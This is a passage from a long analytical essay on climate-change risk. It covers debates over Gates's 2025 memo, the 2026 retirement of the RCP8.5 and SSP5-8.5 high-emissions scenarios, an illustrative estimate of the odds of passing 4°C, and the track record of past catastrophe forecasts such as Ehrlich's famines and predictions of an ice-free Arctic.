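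If damages were three times as large, about 11% of income, the return would be 33 cents, so the Paris Agreement would still fail his test. It would pass if damages were nine times as large, which only the most pessimistic economists expect. But the 11 cents depends just as much on the cost of cutting emissions, and solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper than economists assumed in older models.

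The Nobel laureate economist Joseph Stiglitz reviewed Lomborg's book harshly in the *New York Times*. He argued that Lomborg relied on a model that underestimates the damage from climate change and paid too little attention to risk.

Gates (2025) came to a similar ranking from a different starting point in *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo he published on 28 October 2025, just before the UN climate summit in Brazil. He has invested billions in clean energy and calls every tenth of a degree of warming that people prevent "hugely beneficial". He expects 2 to 3°C of warming by 2100 but rejects what he calls the "doomsday view" that this will destroy civilisation.

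Gates's argument is mostly about shrinking aid budgets. He writes that heat kills about 500,000 people a year, while malaria, tuberculosis, childbirth and other health problems linked to poverty kill about 8 million. The vaccine fund Gavi has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, or about $1,160 per life, yet it faces a 25% cut. Gates also cites University of Chicago researchers who found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when the projections account for economic growth in poor countries. He concludes that development protects people from the climate.

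Unlike the Energy Department's authors, Gates does not think warming will save lives overall. He agrees that cold kills many more people than heat, nearly ten times as many by his figures, but he reports that the best estimates show a net rise in deaths, mostly in developing countries.

Some of Gates's examples are weaker than his statistics. He describes an unnamed poor country that banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions and ruined its harvests. This is apparently Sri Lanka, whose government mainly cited health and the cost of imports when it imposed the ban in 2021. Gates also told reporters that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming to be rid of malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025). Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so that would probably be a good trade, but nobody can offer it, because most of the money that cuts emissions pays for power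 stations, cars and factories, and would not go to malaria nets if less were spent on clean energy.

Several climate scientists criticized Gates's memo. Hayhoe said that climate change undermines spending on health and poverty rather than competing with it for money. Mann objected that nobody could restore the planet after wrecking it. Kristie Ebi, a health researcher at the University of Washington, agreed that health should come first but thought Gates had assumed that nothing else would change while clean technology improved. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton feared that opponents of climate action would misuse the memo. Within days Trump announced that Gates had admitted being wrong about climate change, which Gates called a gigantic misreading.

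The climate economist Gernot Wagner also saw how easily people could quote the memo selectively. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, he called the memo "less blueprint than Rorschach test".

In their replies, Ebi and Hayhoe accept most of Gates's facts and disagree with him mainly about the time frame. Gates compares today's deaths from disease with today's deaths from heat, a comparison that strongly favors vaccines. But the deaths from today's emissions will occur over centuries, and better health care now will prevent only some of them.

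### Hulme, Nordhaus and Shellenberger on catastrophe

Gates's memo delighted Hulme, who teaches at Cambridge and founded the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute. In *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, Hulme (2025) joked that Gates might have been reading his books. He wrote that the risk from climate change is real, but "it is a relative one–it is not existential", and that global temperature is a poor target for policy.

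In *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023), Hulme argues against "climatism", the habit of treating human-caused climate change as the main explanation for whatever goes wrong in the world, and therefore treating stopping it as the answer. One example is the Syrian civil war, which politicians and journalists often linked to a drought made worse by warming. Hulme and three colleagues examined this claim in 2017 and found no clear evidence that human-caused warming had contributed to the drought. They also found far less migration from the countryside than the usual story assumes. Blaming the climate also takes attention away from the government, which mismanaged the water and shot protesters.

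Hulme also dislikes the language of emergency, because an emergency gives leaders a reason to push aside other goals and ordinary political argument. Davidson and Kemp share some of this concern. Hulme's attack on temperature targets is weaker. Temperature largely determines how much extra heat, sea level rise and heavy rain people have to cope with, even if, as he and Gates argue, it is a poor measure of whether they are thriving. A government can track it alongside poverty and disease.

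Ted Nordhaus, William Nordhaus's nephew, co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours nuclear power and new technology. In a 2025 essay, *Why I Stopped Being a Climate Catastrophist*, he wrote that he used to expect about 5°C of warming this century and thought this would be catastrophic. Most estimates are now 3°C or less. He argues that the people who had warned about 5°C now describe 3°C as catastrophic instead of becoming less alarmed.

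Someone who expects less warming than before can still be equally worried if the evidence shows that each degree does more harm than previously thought. The IPCC's 2022 report placed high risks at lower temperatures than its 2014 report had. That justifies some of the continued worry, but it doesn't show that 3°C would be as bad as people once expected 5°C to be.

Michael Shellenberger, the institute's other founder, went much further in *Apocalypse Never* (2020). In an article promoting the book, he apologised on behalf of environmentalists for a "climate scare". He wrote that climate change is not making natural disasters worse, and that fires have declined by 25% worldwide since 2003. The climate scientist Tom Wigley praised the book warmly, but most scientists who publicly reviewed his claims did not. Climate Feedback's reviewers found that the article mixed accurate and inaccurate statements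 to support a misleading argument. Peter Gleick, a water and climate scientist, wrote in *Yale Climate Connections* that nothing in the book was both new and right.

The claim about fires is a fair example of what the reviewers objected to. The area that burns each year worldwide has fallen by about a quarter, mainly because farmers have turned savannas into fields, which burn less. But forest fires in places like the western United States have become larger and more severe, partly because warming dries out the vegetation. Shellenberger's claim about disasters also confuses the number of deaths with the severity of the weather. Deaths from storms and floods have fallen by about 90% in a century, as Gates points out, mostly because of better warnings and stronger buildings. Over the same period, heatwaves and downpours have become more intense.

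## How likely extreme warming is: the dispute over RCP8.5

Ted Nordhaus once expected 5°C of warming this century, which is roughly what climate models project under RCP8.5, the highest of the four emissions scenarios that researchers used for most of the 2010s. Thousands of papers relied on RCP8.5, and many described it as the path the world was on. In April 2026 the scientists who design the scenarios dropped its successor, SSP5-8.5, because they no longer considered such high emissions plausible. Within weeks Donald Trump told his followers that the UN had admitted its projections were wrong.

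### How the top scenario became "business as usual"

Scenario designers used to start with a story about future population, wealth and fuel use. They worked out emissions from the story, and climate modellers then worked out the warming. In the mid-2000s the modellers needed new inputs quickly, so the designers reversed the order. They picked four levels of "radiative forcing", the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and left the stories for later. Each scenario is named for its level in 2100, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly 4 watts per square metre, so RCP8.5 is equivalent to a little more than two doublings.

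Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) described RCP8.5 in detail. The scenario assumes no climate policy, fast population growth and slow income growth. By 2100, coal use rises about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple. This didn't look absurd at the time, because global emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

RCP8.5 sat near the 90th percentile of the published no-policy scenarios, meaning that about nine in ten had lower emissions. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that nobody designed these scenarios to be equally likely, so the ranking doesn't imply a 10% chance of emissions that high. A team that publishes twenty variants of one idea counts twenty times, and if most teams share a mistaken assumption about coal, the whole distribution shifts.

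The other three scenarios in the set all assumed some climate policy, so RCP8.5 was the only one available for showing what would happen without it, and many called it "business as usual". The designers had warned against treating it as the no-policy version of the other three. Each of the four came from a different computer model with its own assumptions about population and the economy, so the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 did not isolate the effect of policy. The US government's 2018 climate assessment still used the difference to show what policy could achieve, and more than half of its references to these scenarios were to RCP8.5, according to Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*.

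"Business as usual" can mean a world with no climate policy, which is what RCP8.5 assumed. It can also mean what will happen if people carry on as they are, which RCP8.5 never represented. As late as 2021, two senior American scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, wrote that the label "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). They defined it by the absence of climate policy, which fits the scenario's design, but most readers would take it as a prediction.

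The next set of scenarios, from 2017, again included accounts of how society might develop. In the top scenario, SSP5-8.5, the population was smaller and much richer than in RCP8.5 and burned fossil fuels freely. The designers found that 8.5 watts per square metre could arise only in a narrow range of circumstances, but they kept it as the top level because climate modellers wanted results they could compare with earlier ones.

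### The argument over coal

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, two researchers in Canada, published a damaging criticism of RCP8.5. They argued that energy modellers had based their projections of coal use on all the coal in the ground, though much of it may never be worth mining. The model behind RCP8.5 also assumed that coal would keep getting cheaper to extract while solar, wind and nuclear power stopped improving, and that people would turn coal into car fuel when oil ran short. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi called such a future "exceptionally unlikely" and said researchers should stop giving the scenario priority.

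Other researchers cited the paper only 30 times in its first three years. A shorter article by Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, which *Nature* published in January 2020, has had more than 1,300 citations. Hausfather and Peters also thought RCP8.5 increasingly implausible, and objected that people were treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They expected about 3°C of warming. But they were willing to keep the scenario in use if researchers labelled it an unlikely worst case. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. complains in *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past* (2025) that climate scientists embraced this milder criticism because it let them carry on as before.

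Pielke had by then written a long critique of his own with Ritchie. A shorter version, *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), called the misuse of scenarios "pervasive and consequential". Pielke and Ritchie saw consequences well beyond academic journals. Financial regulators ask banks to test their loans against climate projections, and engineers use the same projections to design bridges and flood barriers. If the scenario behind those projections is far too high, banks and engineers may spend money in the wrong places.

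Some critics of RCP8.5 strongly favoured climate action. Michael Liebreich, a clean-energy analyst, recalls in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* that he invented the hashtag #RCP85isBollox because he thought it dangerous to build the case for action on a wildly implausible scenario.

Defenders of the scenario had several replies, and they vary in quality.

One argument for using RCP8.5 was that heating could reach 8.5 watts per square metre with lower emissions than the scenario assumes, if warming makes soils, forests and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) made this point, though it put SSP5-8.5 in the extreme tail of likely emissions. The argument is a reason to study very high concentrations, but it doesn't make them likely or support the scenario's coal assumptions.

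Others noted that actual emissions had tracked RCP8.5 closely. That match lasted until the early 2010s, when emissions growth slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5. The early match was weak evidence that emissions would keep following RCP8.5, because all the scenarios stay fairly close together for the first decade or two.

The best defence of using RCP8.5 is that climate modellers need a strong signal. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, Gavin Schmidt (2026), director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gives the example of the last IPCC assessment, which described the world at 2, 3 and 4°C of warming. The IPCC needed enough model runs that reached 4°C, and in practice only those using SSP5-8.5 did. These results are still useful, because a heatwave in a 4°C world is much the same however the world got there, but their dates no longer hold. A study that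 found severe crop losses "by 2080" under RCP8.5 may be right about the losses but wrong about when, or whether, they will happen.

Schmidt's other example is weaker. Models of the Greenland ice sheet showed slower melting than was observed, even when researchers ran them with RCP8.5, so he suggests that an exaggerated input might give a more realistic answer. It might, but only because one error would offset another, and nobody would know by how much.

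In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Schmidt was happy for scientists to stop saying "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". It mattered to anyone planning a sea wall, but it made no substantive difference to climate modellers, because their models respond to gases in the air regardless of why people emitted them.

The IPCC moved towards the critics' position. Its 2021 report assigned no likelihoods to scenarios, but said the likelihood of emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 was considered low. In 2022 the IPCC wrote that scenarios with emissions that high were useful only as high-end, high-risk cases, but could not be ruled out.

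### What the 2026 scenarios changed

Work on the new set of scenarios began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. The designers took comments from an advisory group of more than 80 people and held two public reviews. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions on the scale of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They attributed this to the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

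They use "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible likelihood, and they admit that this is a subjective judgement. Pielke went too far when he wrote that they had conceded these scenarios "describe impossible futures". He also says they declared SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the old scenarios, implausible. The sentence he relies on mentions only SSP5-8.5, although every new scenario does have lower total emissions than SSP3-7.0.

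The designers released the final emissions data in September. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so the differences below come from emissions alone. The ranges cover 90% of the model runs.

| | Old set (2017) | New set (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scenario | SSP5-8.5 | High |
| Warming by 2100 | 4.7°C (3.5–6.2) | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 7,600 | 3,820 |
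| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 126 | 55 |
| Lowest scenario | SSP1-1.9 | Very low |
| Warming by 2100 | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 110 | 310 |

The highest scenario in each of the three previous generations, going back to 2000, reached between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming. The current generation is the first in which that figure has fallen.

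The new High scenario is meant to be extreme. On top of the policy rollback and the divided world, it assumes that clean technology stops getting cheaper. Detlef van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that some scientists in the process had still expected a more extreme top scenario. Pielke objects that High is too extreme because it burns more fossil fuel than all known reserves. Van Vuuren and his co-authors acknowledge this, but point out that total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those not yet profitable to mine, are larger still.

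Emissions in the High scenario have also fallen since April. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, compared the placeholder data with the final version and found that High's fossil emissions to 2100 had dropped by about a fifth, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes. But Hausfather's estimate of the warming was 3.3°C in both May and September, probably because other gases, or a smaller cooling effect from air pollution, made up the difference.

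The lowest scenario also changed, though this got less attention. The previous one, SSP1-1.9, assumed that the world would start cutting emissions steeply in 2020, which did not happen. Warming on the new lowest path peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century, and bringing it back down requires 655 billion tonnes of carbon removal by 2150. The new path has a 90% chance of passing 1.5°C and a 30% chance of passing 2°C. Van Vuuren told Harvey that, because the most ambitious goals are now so hard to reach, "we are in a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago".

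That is hard to reconcile with a 1.4°C drop at the upper end of the range, unless one cares mainly about the Paris targets. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding mass death or societal collapse would reasonably say the situation has improved.

The outlook has improved less for people living after 2100. Harvey reports that the High scenario puts the world on track for around 5°C by 2150, about what RCP8.5 gave for 2100. Hausfather's September figures are lower: they imply a middle result a little above 4°C and give a 20% chance of passing 5°C.

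### How much of the drop is real progress?

Hausfather attributes 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old top scenario and current policies to real progress, based on a calculation by Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*.

They reason that RCP8.5 is the wrong starting point, since it was always at the top of the range. The best available guess at where the world was heading is the average of all the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 database, which comes to about 3.5°C by 2100. Current policies now lead to about 2.8°C on the figures available in May. So:

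3.5°C − 2.8°C = 0.7°C

The remaining 1.0°C is the distance between RCP8.5 and an ordinary no-policy scenario. (With the final September figure of 2.9°C for current policies, the credit shrinks to 0.6°C.)

Two outside estimates from before the Paris Agreement support the starting point. The International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C of warming, and Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows national policies, expected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for existing policies has since fallen to 2.6°C.

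Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, argues that the scenario was wrong from the day it appeared. He compares crediting climate policy to a father who extrapolates his teenage son's growth spurt, predicts that the boy will be nine feet tall, feeds him a balanced diet, and then congratulates himself when the boy stops at six foot two. Coal's share of world energy began to fall around 2013, before the Paris Agreement, and the price of solar panels had been dropping for fifty years. The scenario wrongly assumed that both trends would reverse.

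The two sides disagree less about RCP8.5 itself than they seem to. Hausfather, Peters and Forster accept that its tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but they maintain that a doubling was possible. The disagreement is therefore about the 3.5°C average. Pielke argues that *all* the old scenarios relied on a return to coal. If so, the average was also too high, and the true credit is below 0.7°C.

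Pielke is right that an average of published scenarios is no better as a forecast than the 90th percentile was. Peters has made the same criticism of the IPCC, in a paper with Ida Sognnaes arguing that statistics from the scenario database may reflect quirks of the models. But Pielke overstates how widely the scenarios share the coal problem. According to an IPCC passage he quotes, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that coal use in the most optimistic no-policy scenario was broadly in line with history. The database also probably includes some scenarios that already allowed for cheaper clean energy, which would make the 3.5°C figure too low.

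Pielke also treats falling solar prices as something that would have happened anyway. Hausfather and his co-authors reply that governments helped to bring them down, through American research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and huge Chinese investment since. Ritchie seems to have once agreed, since he and Hausfather wrote in 2019 that the projection of 3°C instead of 4 or 5°C reflected progress in decarbonisation, and also suggested that the coal boom of the 2000s had been untypical.

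The 0.7°C figure is a rough guess with a wide margin on either side, because nobody can observe this century without climate policy. It is still much better founded than the claim governments adopted at the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025. Their text credits collective progress with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C "according to some projections" to 2.3–2.5°C if countries deliver their latest pledges. That comparison starts from the top of the old range and relies on pledges that countries have not yet fulfilled.

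### The chance of passing 4°C

Some researchers have tried to put odds on future emissions, but Van Vuuren and his co-authors assign none to their scenarios, because doing so takes subjective judgements that the field doesn't share. They say only that they expect the highest and lowest paths to be less likely than those in between. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Harvey that this reluctance is partly why people misunderstood RCP8.5, since users had to judge the likelihood for themselves.

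The example below therefore uses invented weights of 20% for High, 60% for Medium and 20% for Medium-low (current policies until 2040, then cuts to net zero by 2100).

Hausfather gives the middle result for each scenario and the level that only 5% of his model runs exceed. Suppose the results follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve stretched towards the hot end. On any such curve, the 5% level lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, measured in logarithms. For High, one standard deviation is therefore:

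ln(4.4 ÷ 3.3) ÷ 1.645 = 0.175

The distance from the middle result to 4°C, in standard deviations, is:

ln(4 ÷ 3.3) ÷ 0.175 = 1.10

About 13.6% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same steps for the other scenarios give:

| Scenario | Middle result | Exceeded by 5% of runs | Chance of passing 4°C by 2100 | Weight (illustrative) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.3°C | 4.4°C | 13.6% | 20% | 2.7% |
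| Medium | 2.9°C | 3.9°C | 3.7% | 60% | 2.2% |
| Medium-low | 2.3°C | 3.3°C | 0.6% | 20% | 0.1% |
| **All three** | | | | 100% | **about 5%** |

The fit is slightly pessimistic. It gives 3.7% for Medium, while Hausfather counted about 3% in the model runs themselves.

Many papers treated SSP5-8.5, a worst-case scenario, as a forecast. Its central estimate is 4.7°C of warming, and the same method puts the chance of passing 4°C at about 80%. Using the scenario as a forecast makes that estimated chance sixteen times higher.

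The 5% depends less on the weights than one might expect. Someone who thinks governments will probably abandon their policies might choose 50, 40 and 10%, which gives about 8%. Someone who expects governments to tighten them could choose 5, 35 and 60%, which gives about 2%. Putting SSP5-8.5 back would change the total most. Giving it a weight of 5% and scaling down the others raises the total from 5% to almost 9%, so it matters whether such emissions are merely unlikely or so unlikely that they can be ignored.

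Only a small part of the 5% comes from uncertainty about the weights. More than half of the 4°C outcomes happen on the High path, but nearly all the rest happen on the Medium path (where policies stay as they are) if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Hausfather's model uses the IPCC's range for sensitivity. If Hansen is right that sensitivity is about 4.5°C, every figure in the table is too low.

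The probability also depends on the year. With Hausfather's odds for 2150 (60% under High, 25% under Medium), the same weights give at least 27%, even if Medium-low adds nothing.

People who worry about the worst outcomes, such as Kemp and his co-authors in *Climate Endgame*, still see 5% as a large chance of something so dangerous. Those who think the danger is overstated can fairly reply that for years much of the literature implied a far higher figure.

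### Trump, the press and the scientists' replies

At first almost nobody outside the field noticed the change. Pielke announced it in his newsletter on 29 April and complained in *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* about the silence of the English-language press. On the evening of 16 May, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". The White House amplified the post, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and within 48 hours most big American news organisations had covered the new scenarios.

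Trump presumably meant the IPCC, which had admitted nothing. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that a separate group of researchers designs the scenarios under the World Climate Research Programme, and the IPCC only assesses the results. The *New York Post* and the *Daily Caller* repeated the mistake. The mistake is fairly small, though, because Schmidt himself writes that the IPCC had wanted a set of scenarios spanning the literature, and about a third of the scenario references in its 2013–14 assessment were to RCP8.5.

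The larger error is the word "wrong". People aren't burning coal on the scale that RCP8.5 assumed, but the calculation of the warming that would follow still stands. Trump's own government had been more careful a year earlier. An executive order of May 2025 criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and noted that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Hausfather and Peters had written almost exactly the same thing in 2020. Hausfather and his co-authors found it ironic that Trump mocked high-emissions scenarios while dismantling climate policy and keeping coal plants open, which is roughly what the new High scenario assumes.

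In a parliamentary debate on 20 May, Germany's far-right AfD used the news to argue for undoing the country's climate policies. Niklas Höhne, who runs the NewClimate Institute, called this a diversionary tactic, according to Brändlin (2026) in *Extreme climate scenario fades, but warming continues*. Friederike Otto told the same outlet that the end of the scenario was "fundamentally good news" but no reason for complacency. The French climate scientist Christophe Cassou said the world had avoided the worst case because governments had taken political measures, and that scientists "haven't been alarmist at all".

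Cassou's defence is too sweeping. The people who designed RCP8.5 weren't alarmist, since they presented it as the top of a range. But van Vuuren, who led the design of the original four scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that papers calling it business as usual were "incorrect". A reader who trusted those papers would have taken 4°C or more of warming this century as the expected outcome. Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame the mislabelling partly on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

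Schmidt reacted most angrily, calling the popular account of the change "bad faith BS" because the designers replace the scenarios for every new round of modelling and had planned this update for years. He is right about the schedule, but the outcome was unusual, because the top of the range had barely moved in the three previous rounds.

In *Not the Droids You are Looking For*, Pielke reviewed the coverage and concluded that newspapers that had spent years running stories based on RCP8.5 were now playing down its retirement. He objected to their calling it a "worst case" because its creators had built it as a baseline. But Riahi and colleagues, who created it, described it as both a baseline without any climate target and the upper bound of the set. Much of the dispute since then has come from people quoting only half of that description.

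Schmidt and Pielke agree on more than their tone suggests. Schmidt accepts that banks and consultants have treated scenarios as predictions, and that a decade is far too long to wait for new ones. Pielke accepts that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses, and writes that the case for strong climate policy doesn't depend on RCP8.5. Both want the scenarios updated about once a year, as the International Energy Agency does with its own.

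## What past forecasts of catastrophe show

Many people mistook the RCP8.5 scenario for a forecast, but people have also made real forecasts of catastrophe, and the dates of many have passed. In *Skeptic*, an American magazine that examines doubtful claims, the geochemist Marc Defant listed a number of them. One is President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that world oil production would peak in the early 1980s, which Defant calls alarmism (Defant 2026, *A Skeptic’s Guide to Environmental Alarmism*). Issues & Insights asks why most of the media still treat people like Guy McPherson and the biologist Paul Ehrlich as respected experts.

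Lists like these suggest that the latest warning is wrong too. Whether that follows depends on who made the earlier forecasts, exactly what they predicted, and how the compiler chose which ones to include.

### Seventy-nine forecasts

The most systematic list, *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), covers 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By 2021, the predicted dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 forecasts were wrong.

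The 48 failures don't measure how often climate forecasts succeed, because if one of the forecast apocalypses had happened, nobody would have been left to compile the list in 2019. Rode and Fischbeck themselves say that such forecasts are "observed only in their failure". The failures do show that public figures have repeatedly announced disasters that didn't come.

Rode and Fischbeck (2019) explain in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* that they collected statements by public figures from online sources and internet searches. This method favours widely quoted statements, and critics often quote the failures. It also leaves out the thousands of less dramatic forecasts, about temperature or sea level, that scientists published in the same years.

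Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts of catastrophe, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. The researchers suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science.

Extra attention to forecasts stated without uncertainty could distort what readers see. Suppose, as an invented example, that scientists and non-scientists each make 100 forecasts, and that 19 of the scientists' and 55 of the non-scientists' are stated without uncertainty. Those 74 forecasts are 37% of the total. If they get twice as much attention as the rest, they make up 54% of what people come across.

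### "Twelve years"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which contained two statements that people have confused ever since. The first was that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The second was that, on paths that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

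In 2018 the *Guardian* told readers that they had 12 years, until 2030, to limit climate change catastrophe. A *New York Times* headline warned of a strong risk of crisis as early as 2040. *Why I Believe Climate Change Is Not the End of the World* (Shellenberger 2020) cites that headline as an example of apocalyptic coverage. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if people didn't address climate change, but she later said that she hadn't meant it literally.

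Within a few months, people were describing a condition for meeting a temperature target as a date for the end of the world. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the report's lead authors, publicly asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

Anyone can now check what the IPCC did say. The emissions cut won't happen, since total carbon dioxide emissions will probably set a record in 2026. The warming forecast looks slightly too cautious. Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and is growing by 0.027°C a year, so it will reach 1.5°C in:

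(1.5 − 1.37) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 5 years

Warming is now expected to reach 1.5°C in about 2030, the start of the range the IPCC gave in 2018. Warming has sped up since then, and scientists have also raised their estimate of how much had already happened. If critics say in 2030 that the "12 years" forecast failed because the world is still here, they will be right about Ocasio-Cortez's statement but wrong about the IPCC's, which forecast when warming would reach 1.5°C.

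### An ice-free Arctic

At the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, Al Gore gave a "75% chance" that the Arctic would lose all its ice in some summer months within five to seven years. The forecast failed. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, quotes him accurately but wrongly says he made the remark while collecting a Nobel prize, which he had done in 2007.

Gore attributed the figure to Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Maslowski told *The Times* that he didn't know how Gore had arrived at it and would never give so exact a likelihood. But Maslowski had himself projected a nearly ice-free summer around 2016, give or take three years, by extending the linear trend in ice volume from 1996 to 2007. That forecast also failed, as did Peter Wadhams's forecast for 2018, which Bendell relied on.

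Arctic sea ice reached its 2026 minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remains. The 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years, but *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) reports no significant trend since 2007.

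Thoman also calculates that the typical minimum has fallen by 34% since the early 1980s, a loss of about 2.4 million square kilometres in some 44 years. At that average rate, the Arctic would become ice-free in the 2090s. A trend line through the years since 2007 would never reach that point, while Maslowski's reached it in 2016. Natural swings speed up or slow down the loss for a decade or two at a time, so a forecast that extends a short period mostly projects those swings.

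The IPCC, which used climate models, may have erred in the other direction. In 2007 it reported that late-summer Arctic ice would almost disappear by the latter part of the century in some projections. In 2021 it said the Arctic would probably be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050. It is too early to know which forecast is more accurate. The IPCC has also made an error like Gore's. Its 2007 report gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035. The claim had no proper scientific source, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010.

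### Ehrlich's famines

The failed forecast that critics cite most often concerns food. *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opened with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The book attracted little notice at first but eventually sold millions of copies, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*.

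He revised it in 1971, and the dates moved:

| | 1968 edition | 1971 edition |
|---|---|---|
| When hundreds of millions starve | The 1970s | The 1970s and 1980s |
| Fewest deaths from starvation | 3.5 million in 1968 | 10 million in each year of the 1970s |
| When far more will be starving | "in a decade or so" | "before the end of the century" |
| The period that will "probably tell the story" | The next nine years | The next nine years |

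Ehrlich gave himself an extra decade for the famines but left the nine years as they were, although three of them had gone.

Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, many of them in Bangladesh and Cambodia. The world death rate fell, although Paul Ehrlich had written in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that nothing could stop it from rising. New varieties of wheat and rice, the "green revolution", raised harvests faster than the population grew. Forty years after the book came out, Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that these advances had been more successful than he and his wife Anne, who worked with him, had expected. In a 2015 documentary, though, he said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he wrote the book again.

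Ehrlich was less certain later in the book than on its first page. He wrote that future food supplies were open to debate and that it made sense to plan as if the pessimists were right. In his last chapter, "What If I'm Wrong?", he argued that even if he was, the effort would leave people better fed and housed.

This ignored what the effort might involve. Ehrlich had called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976–77, and officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on sterilisation (Demsas, 2026, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*). Indian politicians and foreign lenders had their own reasons for the campaign, so Ehrlich doesn't bear all the blame. But the false alarm did not leave the people who were sterilised better off.

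Ehrlich died in March 2026. In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a visionary and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. It is hard to see why the quotation marks were needed, since few forecasts have been as specific as his or failed as clearly.

### How climate models have done

Gore's and Ehrlich's forecasts are weak evidence about climate models, whose projections have a separate record. In 2020 Hausfather, Schmidt and two colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and ten matched the warming that followed.

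"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" separates errors in the assumed emissions from errors in how the models responded to them. As an invented example, suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from 0.6 watts per square metre of extra heat, and the world then got 0.2°C from 0.4 watts. The projection was 50% too high, but both the model and the planet warmed by 0.5°C for each extra watt per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

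The middle scenario in Hansen's 1988 projection showed roughly 50% more warming than occurred. This was largely because he assumed people would emit more methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than they did. CFCs are gases once common in fridges and spray cans.

The adjustment is fair as a test of physics, but it would not help someone who had planned a sea wall from the unadjusted number. The study also covers only the global average, which models get right more easily than rainfall in a particular country. Still, most of the forecasts it checked did not fail, contrary to critics' claim that forecasts of this kind always do.

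Later studies also found that many past projections were close to what happened. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that 63 to 83% of the warming projections made by scientists at the oil company Exxon between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the sea level projection in the IPCC's 1996 report, which gave a rise of about 8 cm over 30 years. The sea rose about 9 cm. The total was nearly right partly by luck, since the IPCC had underestimated melting from the ice sheets by more than 2 cm.

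### Do scientists play things down?

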